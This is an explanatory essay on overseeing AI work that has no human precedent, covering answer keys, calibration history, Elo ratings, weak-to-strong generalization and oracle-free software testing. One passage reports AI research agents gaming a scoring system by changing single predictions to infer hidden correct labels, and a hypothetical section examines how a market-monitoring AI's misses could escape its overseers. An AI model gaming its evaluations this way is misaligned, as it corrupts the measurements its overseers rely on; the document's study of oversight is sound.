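# Overseeing AI work that has no human precedent or benchmark

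## What is missing when work has no precedent

Overseeing an artificial intelligence (AI) system means checking what it produces and deciding how far to rely on it. For example, an engineer tests a program that a language model wrote, or a radiologist rechecks a scan that software has already read. Certification is a formal kind of oversight in which a body with some authority states that a system meets a standard, and other people then use the system without checking every result themselves.

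Nearly all ordinary oversight relies on people having done the work first. Radiologists have left behind collections of labelled scans, hospitals know roughly how often a competent reader misses a tumour, and there are still radiologists to ask. Reading scans is an inherited task, one that people did before AI, so answers, experts or rules for judging it already exist. An originated task is one that AI is the first to do, so it has no human performance to compare with and no settled standard. How far anyone can oversee an originated task depends on how much of ordinary oversight still works when no human has done the task.

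### The four supports of oversight

Bank fraud detection is a useful example because the bank has everything it needs to check a model's work. In the usual arrangement, which Huyen describes in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, professional fraud analysts label a set of past transactions as fraudulent or honest, the model labels the same transactions, and the developers count how often the two agree. The analysts' labels serve as an answer key, a set of answers known to be right. The bank also has a judge who can do the work, since it can ask an analyst to look at a disputed case. It has a track record of past losses to compare with the money the model saves. And it has an agreed criterion for good work, which is to stop payments that customers did not authorise and let the others through. Two numbers then describe any checker, human or machine: sensitivity, the share of bad cases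 it flags, and specificity, the share of sound cases it passes.

Without an answer key, evaluators have only opinions to work with. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes how language models, acting as "LLM judges", graded the replies of an AI coach for dental hygiene. The developers could screen the candidate judges and compare them with one another, but could not tell whether any judge was correct. To get further, they planned to rely on a human expert instead.

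When no judge can do the work, people still grade it, but by the wrong criteria. A novice may judge an AI's answer to a medical question by its tone or length. According to *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), a clinician checks whether the answer gets the urgency right, separates established protocols from contested ones, and expresses confidence that fits the evidence.

Without a track record, nobody knows what rate of failure to expect, and this problem is less visible. METR, a nonprofit that measures the capabilities of AI systems, relies on human records. In its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the difficulty of a task is the time *t* that a human expert needs for it. METR fits a curve for the probability that an AI agent succeeds, in its simplest form 1/(1 + e^−(a − b log t)). The agent's "50% time horizon" is the value of *t* at which that probability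 is one half, where b log t = a. An originated task has no *t*, so the formula can't be applied to it. Even for inherited tasks, human time is an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) points out that METR used a heuristic estimate for tasks on which no human succeeded, and calculates that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the growth trend would barely change.

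People notice an agreed criterion less than any other support while they have it. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists agreement on what good solutions are first among the properties that make it easy to train AI for a task. Huyen gives a small example of what happens without such agreement. Three open-source tools are meant to measure the "faithfulness" of an AI's answer to its source text. MLflow scores it from 1 to 5, Ragas gives 0 or 1, and LlamaIndex gives yes or no. Their instructions also differ, so one answer could get a 3, a 1 and a "no". Grading more carefully would not settle which result to trust, because the tools define faithfulness differently.

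*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls a task crisp if it has clear criteria on which experts reliably agree, as with proving a theorem. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. As *Benchmarking real work* points out, a task can be fuzzy because its goal is unclear, or because the goal is clear but it is hard to check whether someone has reached it.

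Engineers distinguish between verification, which means checking whether the work meets the criterion, and validation, which means checking whether the criterion is the right one. If a bridge carries the load in its specification, it passes verification, even if the specification assumed lorries of half the real weight. Only validation would reveal that error.

People can oversee fuzzy work as long as competent judges exist. METR recently asked AI models to design new evaluations of AI and had its own researchers score the designs. The researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). There is no answer key for a good evaluation, but the researchers could judge the designs because they design evaluations for a living.

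### Three situations that look alike

Talk of AI "beyond human level" covers situations in which quite different things are missing.

Sometimes AI outperforms every person at a task people already do, and chess is the standard example. The criterion for success is still checkmate, and there is a long track record, though it only goes up to the level of the strongest human players. However, no human judge can now do the work as well as the machine, and the answer keys that human judges wrote have begun to go out of date. Research on scalable oversight, meaning methods that let a weaker judge supervise a stronger AI system, largely addresses this problem.

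A new answer to an old question can still be judged by a criterion that people already agree on. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) lists several open problems in mathematics that AI agents have solved, including the Navier–Stokes problem, which carried a Millennium Prize. Nobody had an answer key, but mathematicians had long agreed on what a proof is, and they can check a proof that they could not have found. A new treatment for an old disease also has an agreed criterion, whether more patients get well, though checking it can take years.

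Some originated tasks have no settled criterion for success. They also have no answer key, practised judge or track record, and examining the output more closely does not help until somebody has said what it should be like. Validating a criterion has to come first, because there is nothing yet to verify the output against. For some of these tasks, whoever wants the work can quickly name a physical result to test for, and the task then resembles an open problem in mathematics.

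*Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), makes a distinction similar to the one between inherited and originated tasks. It calls AI "quantitatively" superhuman when the AI does what people do, only faster, more accurately or with more data, and "qualitatively" superhuman when the AI goes beyond the scope of human abilities. The framework leaves the qualitative kind for later versions. The OECD's distinction concerns ability, whereas the one between inherited and originated tasks concerns standards, so the two can classify the same work differently. An AI that watches ten thousand conversations at once may need only speed, but there may still be no one who can say what watching them well would mean.

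### Manheim's argument from chess and medicine

In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim uses chess to illustrate how human grading can fail once AI surpasses the graders. The example begins in 1970, with someone who wants to measure progress in chess programs. Mac Hack VI wins some tournaments but is no match for a grandmaster, so grandmasters grade the programs' moves. For decades, the ranking by grades would have roughly matched the programs' real strength. In the late 1990s this method would have begun to fail, because the moves that grandmasters prefer are not always the ones that win. A decade later every engine was stronger than the graders, and their grades would have been meaningless.

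Chess engines can be judged without grandmasters' grades because chess is a contest. Engines play one another, and Elo ratings rank them by the results. The results also showed that engines stayed fairly close to the best humans for about ten years after the computer Deep Blue and only then pulled far ahead, which a grandmaster playing against them might not have noticed. Manheim argues that most work has no opponent. When work has neither a contest nor an objective measure, nothing replaces expert grades once they become unreliable.

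Manheim's main example is medical software that finds a cancer on a scan where no doctor can see one. Doctors wrote the answer key and labelled that scan cancer-free, so the software's correct answer is marked wrong. Suppose doctors label 1,000 scans and get 50 wrong, each time missing a tumour too faint for the human eye. Software that copies the doctors exactly scores 1,000, while software that reads every scan correctly scores 950, so a hospital that chooses by score buys the less accurate product. A year later, some of those patients will have a cancer that anyone can see. The labels could then be corrected if someone went back to check, but Manheim thinks it unlikely that anyone will.

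With treatment, even that chance may be lost. If an AI recommends a drug that would work better but that the guidelines advise against, the doctors mark the advice as an error and do not follow it. No patient takes the drug, so no result shows that the doctors were wrong.

Something close to the diagnostic case has happened in theoretical physics. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished research problems, with solutions by the experts who set them, and gave them to AI agents. They first marked several answers by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong, but a second look showed that the subtle errors were in the experts' own solutions. After the corrections, the model had 49 of 50 right in its best run. Chandra and colleagues could correct their key because the experts were still able to redo the calculations, which is possible only while the judges can follow the work.

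Manheim's conclusion is too strong for medicine as a whole, because a randomised trial can show that a treatment is better whether or not any doctor understands why. The argument does hold against routinely scoring AI by expert opinion, which is how most medical AI is evaluated. It also explains why the trial might never take place, since people are unlikely to test advice that looks like a blunder.

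### Tests made for people

If an overseer cannot check the output, they can judge the process, meaning the steps that produced it. The two judgments can differ, since a language model may reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and a careful method may still end in a wrong diagnosis. Which is easier to judge depends on the task. Huyen notes that in chess, the final result is easier to evaluate than the strength of a single move.

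Occupational licensing combines the two, and it is the most developed system people have for deciding who may do a job. In 2022 the OECD tried to adapt it to AI. Kalamova's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* reports on two pilot studies. In July of that year, 12 computer scientists considered 13 tasks from German and American exams in six occupations, including nursing, cosmetology and metalwork. No AI system sat the exams. The experts stated how confident they were that AI could do each task, first considering only the final result and then considering each subtask a human would carry out.

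The experts' average confidence that AI could do a task ranged from 10% to 92%. A simple majority agreed on nine of the 13 tasks, judging that AI could do four and could not yet do five. But one expert's average over all the tasks was 30% and another's was 73%, and the exams were partly responsible for the disagreement. One task asked for a three-dimensional computer model of a part without saying whether the part was a cup or a car. A chemical hair treatment with a long description got 19% and a manicure with a short one got 35%, but Kalamova could not tell whether the manicure was easier or its description had left out the hard parts. Human candidates know the missing context from their training, but the experts had to guess it, and some looked it up online.

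In September the same project tried again with nine of the tasks, asking the experts to rate AI on general capabilities, such as dexterity or logical reasoning, and to compare each rating with what the job requires of a person. This went worse. The experts did not know what "human-level" meant on the scale, whether "better" meant faster or more accurate, or whether to picture a humanoid robot or a specialised machine. Some doubted that breaking a job into the steps a human takes was the right way to describe it for a machine. The ratings date from before ChatGPT and are long obsolete, but the difficulties do not depend on how good AI was in 2022.

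The OECD then stopped rating AI on occupational tasks in this way and built nine scales of general ability. Each has five levels, and the top level is performance that simulates every aspect of the human ability. The OECD considers it an advantage to base the scales on human abilities, because these change slowly and so the scales stay stable as AI changes. In 2026 it compared AI's levels on those scales with the requirements of existing occupations. This is sensible for inherited work, but an originated task doesn't belong to an existing occupation, so there is no list of requirements to compare with.

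A more basic objection is that a test made for people may not measure the same thing in a machine. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare the practice to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The device may show a number, and if the number is zero nobody concludes that the robot has died. A psychological or educational test, they argue, is an instrument that its makers have calibrated on a particular population. The makers choose a trait, write questions that should depend on it, give them to a sample of people and keep the questions that behave as the theory predicts. In the simplest model the score on question *i* is

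X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i,

where ξ is the hidden trait, λ_i says how strongly the question responds to it, α_i is a fixed offset and ε_i is noise. To compare two groups on the test, one needs "measurement invariance": among subjects with the same value of ξ, the distribution of scores must be the same whichever group they belong to. If λ_i has one value for people and another for language models, equal scores do not mean equal amounts of the trait.

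Their worked example is a common personality questionnaire, scored from 1 to 5, on which human averages lie between 2.89 and 3.66. Many questions are scored in reverse, so a model that gives the same answer to every question also lands near the middle and looks human. Their argument about professional exams is less exact. They say that AI results on the bar exam encouraged misplaced trust, and they mention three lawyers whom a Wyoming judge sanctioned for citing cases that an AI had invented, but those lawyers may never have heard of the exam results.

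How much this matters depends on what the test is for. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can rank similar models reliably, and deny only that the scores measure a trait such as intelligence. When the test is the job itself, such as sorting a list, passing it shows that the job was done, and there is no need to infer a hidden trait. A licensing exam is in between. It samples a few hours of work and relies on people who can do the sample usually being able to do the rest, an inference nobody has justified for machines. Sühr and colleagues want new tests made for AI, but admit that it is unclear which systems would form the population for calibrating them. For an originated task, that population might be a single system.

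### A hypothetical case: the agent-market monitor

The following example is invented, and no such system exists. Picture a market in which thousands of AI agents trade for different owners, and a further AI, the agent-market monitor, that watches all of them for harmful joint behaviour: harm that comes from what the agents do together, even when each one alone keeps to the rules. No person has done this job. It has human neighbours, since fraud analysts look for bad payments and regulators look for traders who manipulate prices, and for the cases that their rules describe, those rules would carry over. For everything else, the person who oversees the monitor would not know

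- what counts as harm. If a thousand agents raise their prices in the same minute, they may have learned to collude, or they may have read the same news.
- how often harm happens, and so how many alarms to expect.
- what the monitor misses. Nobody else is watching the whole market, so a missed case leaves no trace unless it ends in visible damage.
- what would be a good score. No human rate of success exists to beat or fall short of.
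- what the monitor's mistakes look like. Bowkis and colleagues warn of "alien mistakes", which do not resemble human ones and which reviewers therefore fail to spot. If the monitor and the traders come from the same underlying model, they may also share blind spots.
- whether the monitor's stated reasons for an alarm are sound, given that no one can follow thousands of agents at once to check.
- whether an alarm was right, even afterwards. If the overseer halts trading and nothing happens, that fits a false alarm as well as it fits a disaster averted. Letting the market run on would be more informative and possibly ruinous, which puts the job among the tasks that *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes as "unsafe to verify".

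Counting alarms would not fill the gaps. Suppose the monitor reviews N = 10,000 episodes of trading in a month, of which an unknown number H are harmful, and that it has sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*. The expected number of alarms is sH + (1 − c)(N − H). If it raises 120 alarms, there may have been 100 harmful episodes, of which it caught 90, along with 30 false alarms. There could also have been 1,000 harmful episodes, of which it caught 100 and missed 900, with 20 false alarms. Or there may have been none, and all 120 alarms were false. The overseer has one equation with three unknowns (H, *s* and *c*), and so cannot tell from the monthly total whether the monitor caught most of the harmful episodes, missed most of them, or raised only false alarms.

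## Building a measure with nothing to check it against

The person who oversees the agent-market monitor can't find out how often it errs just by comparing its alarms with those of a second, trusted monitor, because nobody would have had anything to check the second monitor against either. People need a good instrument to find out which readings are right, but they need to know which readings are right to tell whether an instrument is good. Anyone who measures a new quantity starts with this problem. People have solved it before, most famously with temperature, and the philosopher Hasok Chang traces how they did it in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

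### From touch to an absolute scale

Before there were thermometers, people judged heat by touch, which is a poor guide. Lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has just been in hot water and warm to one that has just been in cold. But touch was good enough to establish that liquid in a tube rises when its surroundings get clearly hotter. The earliest instruments had no numbers and showed only which of two things was hotter. Once people trusted the instruments for that, they began to trust them over touch when the two disagreed. For example, a deep cellar feels cool in summer and warm in winter, but the liquid in the tube hardly moves all year.

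A numbered temperature scale needs fixed points that anyone can reproduce. Melting ice worked well, but water didn't always boil at the same temperature. One eighteenth-century thermometer, by the London maker George Adams, has two boiling points, eight degrees Fahrenheit apart, for water that begins to boil and water that boils "vehemently". Jean-André De Luc, a physicist from Geneva, shook the air out of a flask of water and heated it to 112°C before it boiled. People could discover this variation with thermometers that had themselves been marked using boiling water, because even a badly marked thermometer can show that water boils hotter in one flask than in another. A committee of the Royal Society recommended using the steam above the water instead, because its temperature was steadier.

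That left the degrees in between. Chang calls the difficulty the problem of nomic measurement. The experimenter wants the temperature T but can see only the height h of a liquid, and so needs a rule T = f(h). To find the rule by experiment, they would already have to know T. Lecture slides from NYU reproduce Chang's comparison of three thermometers, each with 0 at the freezing point, 100 at the boiling point and equal divisions between:

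| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Most physicists thought that temperature was a real property, not something they could define by choosing a liquid, and that at most one liquid's readings could be right. De Luc tried to find out which by mixing equal weights of water at 0 and at 100 degrees. The mixture should be at 50 degrees, and the mercury thermometer read closest to that. His critics replied that the mixture should be at 50 only if water takes the same amount of heat to warm by one degree anywhere on the scale, and nobody could check that without a thermometer.

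In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault evaluated thermometers by testing whether those of the same type agreed with each other, which he could do without knowing the true temperature. If two mercury thermometers in the same bath give different readings, at least one is wrong. At high temperatures, the readings of mercury thermometers differed by several degrees because different sorts of glass expand differently. Regnault chose air thermometers because their readings stayed nearly the same when he varied the glass and the pressure of the air.

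A test like this can only rule instruments out, since a hundred copies of one faulty thermometer would agree perfectly. Regnault never showed that air expands evenly with temperature, and his comparisons stopped at about 340°C. An experimenter can always think of another condition to vary. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, someone with training eventually had to judge the agreement good enough to build on.

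Agreement between different kinds of instrument is stronger evidence, because they are less likely to share a fault. In the 1780s the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much small pieces of clay shrank. His conversion to ordinary degrees put the melting point of silver at about 4,700°F, compared with the modern figure of about 1,760°F. Wedgwood's critics used other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. According to further slides from NYU, each of these methods was as poorly founded as the clay, and their main strength, in Chang's view, was that they agreed with one another.

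William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a scale that did not depend on any substance. He imagined a perfect, reversible heat engine that takes in heat Q₁ at a high temperature T₁ and gives off heat Q₂ at a lower temperature T₂, and he defined the temperatures by

T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂.

Suppose a perfect engine runs between the boiling and freezing points of water, and gives off 1,000 units of heat for every 1,366 it takes in. If the two temperatures are set 100 degrees apart, the lower one is T₂ = 100 × 1,000 / 366, or about 273, which is the freezing point of water on the Kelvin scale. Nobody can build a perfect engine, so Kelvin and James Joule forced gases through a porous plug and measured the slight change in temperature, which an ideal gas would not show. From this they calculated how far a real air thermometer departs from the absolute scale. They had to measure the change with ordinary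 thermometers, but the correction was so small that a small percentage error in it hardly mattered.

Chang calls the whole process epistemic iteration, which the HPS Podcast summarises as starting from an imperfect position and using the results of the inquiry to refine and correct it. In a simple model, a standard has an error *e*, and the next standard, built with its help, keeps a fraction *k* of that error. After *n* rounds the error is *k*ⁿ*e*, so with *k* = 0.1 an error of 5 degrees shrinks to 0.005 degrees in three rounds. But if every round also adds the same unnoticed error *b*, the total settles at *b*/(1 − *k*) instead of zero. The readings still become just as steady, so steadiness alone does not show that they are right. In thermometry, people had many chances to notice an error like *b*, because they compared instruments of different kinds and used temperatures in laws about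 gases and engines, and those laws could have failed.

### Weber's detectors and the experimenters' regress

Regnault could put two thermometers in the same bath as often as he liked. Checking a measure is harder when nobody knows whether the thing to be measured has occurred. In the late 1960s the American physicist Joseph Weber reported that his detectors, large aluminium bars, had picked up gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts. He reported about 1,000 times as many as physicists expected from the theory, but six other experiments found none.

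Either Weber's detector was producing false signals or the other detectors were missing real ones. The sociologist Harry Collins argued that the results could not settle which. Physicists can tell whether a detector works only by knowing whether it finds the waves that are there, but they need a working detector to know whether waves are there. Collins called this the experimenters' regress. Godin and Gingras (2002) describe the core of the problem as the lack of a formal test of an apparatus that is independent of the experiment's outcome. *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017) explains that, on Collins's account, such a dispute ends through an agreement that comes essentially from outside the experiment.

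Allan Franklin, a physicist and historian of physics, replied that physicists can calibrate a detector with a surrogate, a signal they produce themselves and so know is there. Weber's critics sent pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them. Weber's method of analysis could not find such pulses, whether he or his critics used it. Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* gives more evidence against him, including a programming error that created false coincidences between his two detectors, and a reported coincidence between recordings actually made four hours apart. By 1975 nearly all physicists had rejected his claim.

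Franklin's reply depends on the surrogate being like the real thing. Collins answers that this can always be disputed, and that Weber could have held out longer by refusing to accept the pulses as a fair test. Weber did this to some extent. He admitted that his critics' method was better at finding short pulses, the kind most physicists expected gravitational waves to produce. But since his own method kept finding signals, he concluded that the real pulses must be longer. This was the same circular reasoning, because it used the disputed detections as evidence about what a fair test would look like.

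Other physicists then tested the suggested differences one at a time. Weber had proposed that the waves might release energy stored in the bar and produce a much larger signal than anyone had calculated. To test this, Ronald Drever and colleagues spent two months feeding pulses too weak to detect into their own bar. Stored energy never made any of the pulses visible. Another group built an experiment as close to Weber's as it could, ran both methods of analysis on its data and found nothing with either.

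If someone objects that the real case may differ from the surrogate, it is possible to say what the difference might be and look for it. But no list of possible differences is complete, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) treats calibration as one of several strategies, none of which guarantees a correct result. *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) describes the outcome as both social and evidential. The experiments alone may not have forced it, but physicists also had good reasons to find the critics more credible. They could also use theory to work out how a passing wave should shake a bar, and therefore why a known push was a reasonable substitute. When the LIGO detectors recorded a gravitational wave in 2015, physicists had calibrated them in a similar way, by pushing on the mirrors with laser light of known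 power.

The overseer of the agent-market monitor has no such theory. They could plant cases of collusion among the trading agents and count how many the monitor catches. Suppose it catches 90%. If a share *q* of real harm resembles the planted cases, and the monitor catches an unknown share *r* of the rest, its true sensitivity is

0.9*q* + *r*(1 − *q*).

With *q* = 0.9, this lies between 81% and 91%, whatever *r* is. With *q* = 0.5, it lies anywhere from 45% to 95%. Planting more cases of the same kind makes the 0.9 measured on planted cases more precise but leaves *q* and *r* as uncertain as before. Planting cases of a different kind, as Drever did with his weak pulses, would help to find where the monitor begins to fail.

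### Elo ratings and what they leave out

Chess avoids the need for a surrogate, because the rules decide who won. Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, turn the results into numbers. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A player with an Elo rating of 1,800 who meets one rated 1,600 has an expected score, E, of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76. After the game, the player's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is the actual score and K sets how fast ratings move. With K = 20, the stronger player gains about 5 points for a win and loses about 15 for a defeat. Wrong initial ratings therefore get corrected as results come in, much as a rough thermometer did.

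The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player in the world would change no prediction. A rating therefore measures a player's strength only relative to the others in the pool. This is usually enough for games, since playing well means beating opponents. Ratings also have no upper limit. By contrast, Manheim notes that the best people and the best AI systems can both get full marks in contest mathematics, at which point the test no longer separates them. Self-driving cars have a similar problem. They have fewer accidents than human drivers, but they keep to the speed limit, so accident counts do not show whether they would still be safer at much higher speeds. Even in chess, ratings do not cover everything, and a later section describes tests of whether an engine's judgements of different positions are consistent with one another.

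Developers use the same mathematics outside games. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses the Bradley–Terry model for training. In this model, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))), where r_A and r_B are the answers' scores. This is Elo's formula with a different unit, but here a judge decides which answer wins, so the scores measure how well the answers please that judge. Experts could rank several agent-market monitors by comparing their reports two at a time, but the top monitor might still miss most of the harm, because the experts would have compared only the reports and not the trading that the reports left out.

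### From tasks people can check to tasks they cannot

When evaluators cannot score an AI system on the task they care about, they often test or train it on a related task with known answers and assume its performance carries over. This uses the same reasoning as Franklin's calibration, with the checkable task in place of the known pulse.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned that assumption into an experiment at OpenAI. They were concerned with a future in which people supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are, and they let a weak model stand in for the people. First they trained a small language model on correct labels. Then they had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. Finally they trained another copy of the strong model on the correct labels, to see what it could do at best.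 Their measure was the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor).

If the supervisor gets 60% right, the student gets 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied all of its supervisor's answers, including the errors, would have a PGR of 0.

The students did better than that. On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it, and nearly 80% when the training also rewarded confident predictions. Results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to everyday human supervision. Burns and colleagues explain the gains as elicitation, meaning that the strong model has already learned much about the task and the weak labels only draw this out. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*,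 prove that this can happen in simple two-layer networks if the strong model has already learned the relevant features.

That condition matters for originated tasks. Burns and colleagues warn that their strong models had read a great deal of human writing, and so had already seen people perform at the level the experiment was trying to elicit. Knowledge beyond the human level might be harder to elicit. No one has written down examples of an originated task, so an evaluator has less reason to think the model has the knowledge. Nor can an evaluator calculate the PGR, because the ceiling in the formula comes from training on correct labels, which don't exist for these tasks.

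By 2026, AI systems were much better than people at raising this number. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. One of the agents' best methods also worked on mathematics and programming, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. A third had reached 0.78 in the original experiments, but when the researchers tried it on a larger model with Anthropic's production systems, it improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they did not get enough out of the larger model and that the method itself may be sound.

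The agents also found ways to cheat. They had no access to the correct labels, but they could submit predictions and get a score back. So they changed a single prediction, checked whether the score rose or fell, and used the change to work out the correct label.

Preference data allows a more direct test of whether gains carry over, because several organisations have collected it for the same broad purpose. Le and colleagues trained weak and strong models on one dataset about helpfulness or harmlessness and tested them on others from the same category. In one case, which used three helpfulness datasets, the strong student beat its weak teacher by 0.33 percentage points on the dataset they had both trained on and by 4.69 points on a second, but fell 2.61 points short of it on a third. A good result on the first dataset therefore did not predict whether the student would beat its teacher on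 the others. This happened even with a training method that Le and colleagues had designed to improve transfer, and that did improve it in most of their comparisons.

Researchers have also asked whether a model that learns from easy examples gets better at hard ones. If it does, people could supervise the problems they understand and leave the model to extend the skill. Some earlier experiments had found that easy training data worked almost as well as hard data. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, suspected that the experimenters had sorted the questions by what people find difficult. They used the results of thousands of language models on six datasets instead, and estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty β for each question from the formula

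P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

This is the Elo curve again, with a question in place of the opponent. The researchers sorted each dataset into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level and tested them on the rest. Training usually helped most on neighbouring levels and less on distant ones, and on very distant levels it sometimes made a model worse than before training. Human ideas of difficulty were a poor guide to difficulty for the models. In a dataset of competition mathematics, the correlation between the two was −0.08 when human difficulty was measured by the number of steps in the solution. An overseer who trains a model on cases that people consider easy may therefore be training it on cases that are hard for the model, or on a mixture.

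The models in that study were small by today's standards, and Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) suggests that the training method matters. In its experiments, models trained on small planning problems improved on larger ones with every method except plain fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct results, worked best. Transferring a procedure to the same kind of problem in a different form, such as from a graph to ordinary language, was harder, though two-stage training helped a good deal.

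For an originated task, the overseer would want to know whether the new work is a larger version of something people can check or a different kind of thing, because the evidence for transfer is better in the first case. But in all of these experiments, the researchers had the answers to the target task, so they could measure how well the skill carried over. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this cannot be measured when nobody can evaluate the target task.

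### When the AI corrects the answer key

Calibration tests an instrument against a standard that is assumed to be correct. Sometimes the standard is wrong, as when GPT-6 Astra's answers led Chandra and colleagues to errors in the answer key for *TheoPhysEval*. This is epistemic iteration on a small scale. The experts' key was good enough to show that the model was very capable at this kind of problem, so its disagreements with the key were worth checking, and checking them improved the key.

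After the corrections, GPT-6 Astra still disagreed with the answer key on one problem, which asks for an equation whose solution is a given curve. No other model solved it either. The key and the model were not wholly independent, because some of the experts had used AI tools to work out their solutions. If an expert's AI assistant and GPT-6 Astra made the same mistake, their answers would match and nobody would recheck them.

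The same thing happens on a larger scale in older physics benchmarks. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review answers marked wrong on six benchmarks. Of the 152 cases they examined from the three benchmarks with publicly sourced questions, the physicists attributed four to model error and the rest to faults in the question, the reference answer or the automatic grader. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. On the physics questions in the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the physicists removed flawed questions and corrected the marking.

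Part of that rise may come from how the questions for review were chosen. On four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues had the physicists review only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed every time. Suppose an answer key has 10 errors in 100 questions. The model answers 98 questions correctly and makes the same mistake as the key on the other two, so it initially scores 92. Reviewing the disagreements uncovers eight errors in the key and raises the score to 100, but the two shared mistakes go unnoticed. To find them, the reviewers would also have to recheck a random sample of the answers on which the model and the key agree. Physicists can do that, but the overseer of the agent-market monitor has nobody who could.

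## Checking answers against one another

Software engineers often have to test programs whose answers nobody can recheck. A "test oracle" is whatever a tester uses to judge if an output is right, such as an answer key or an expert. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described programs as "non-testable" if they have no oracle, or if someone could work out the right output in principle but not in practice. This covers a good deal of ordinary software, since people often write a program because they don't know the answer. If a program returns the shortest route through a large road network, a tester can easily confirm that every road on the route exists, but would have to solve the whole problem again to confirm that no other route is shorter.

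The tester can still ask for several answers and check whether they can all be true together. This consistency check doesn't require the tester to know any of the right answers.

### Testing without an oracle

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed using each answer to design the next test. The tester needs a metamorphic relation, a rule for how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. With the route program, the tester can swap the start and the destination. If every road runs both ways, the shortest distance must stay the same.

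Suppose, for example, that a program calculates sines, and the tester has no table of sines but knows that sin *x* = sin(π − *x*) for every *x*. The tester enters *x* = 1.2 and gets 0.9327, then enters π − 1.2, which is about 1.9416, and gets 0.9516. The two outputs should be equal, so at least one is wrong. Both are wrong in this case, since the true value is 0.9320. The programmer had used the approximation *x* − *x*³/6 + *x*⁵/120, which becomes less accurate as *x* grows.

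If the two outputs had matched, the tester would have learned much less, because a program that returned twice the right sine for every input would also pass this test. That program would fail a test based on another relation, sin 3*x* = 3 sin *x* − 4 sin³*x*, but a program that always returned zero would pass both tests.

Chen and colleagues argue that correct answers are worth following up too. In one of their examples, a program searches the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 for the number 25 and correctly finds it in sixth place. When the tester then has the program search for the neighbouring numbers, 18 and 40, it finds neither, because a bug makes it skip an entry whenever it moves to the right-hand part of the list.

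Differential testing compares two or more programs that should agree. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, describes its use on compilers, which translate programmers' code into machine instructions. The tester gives the same code to several compilers, runs the compiled programs and investigates any difference in their results. Some differences are not bugs, because the standard for the C language leaves certain choices to the compiler. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, therefore built a generator of random test programs that each have only one permitted meaning. In three years they found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

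Comparing compilers can't reveal a mistake they all make. How often this happens depends on whether separately written programs fail independently, which Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million. In the experiment, programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) report in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* that each version was extremely reliable, but that several versions failed on the same input much more often than independence would predict.

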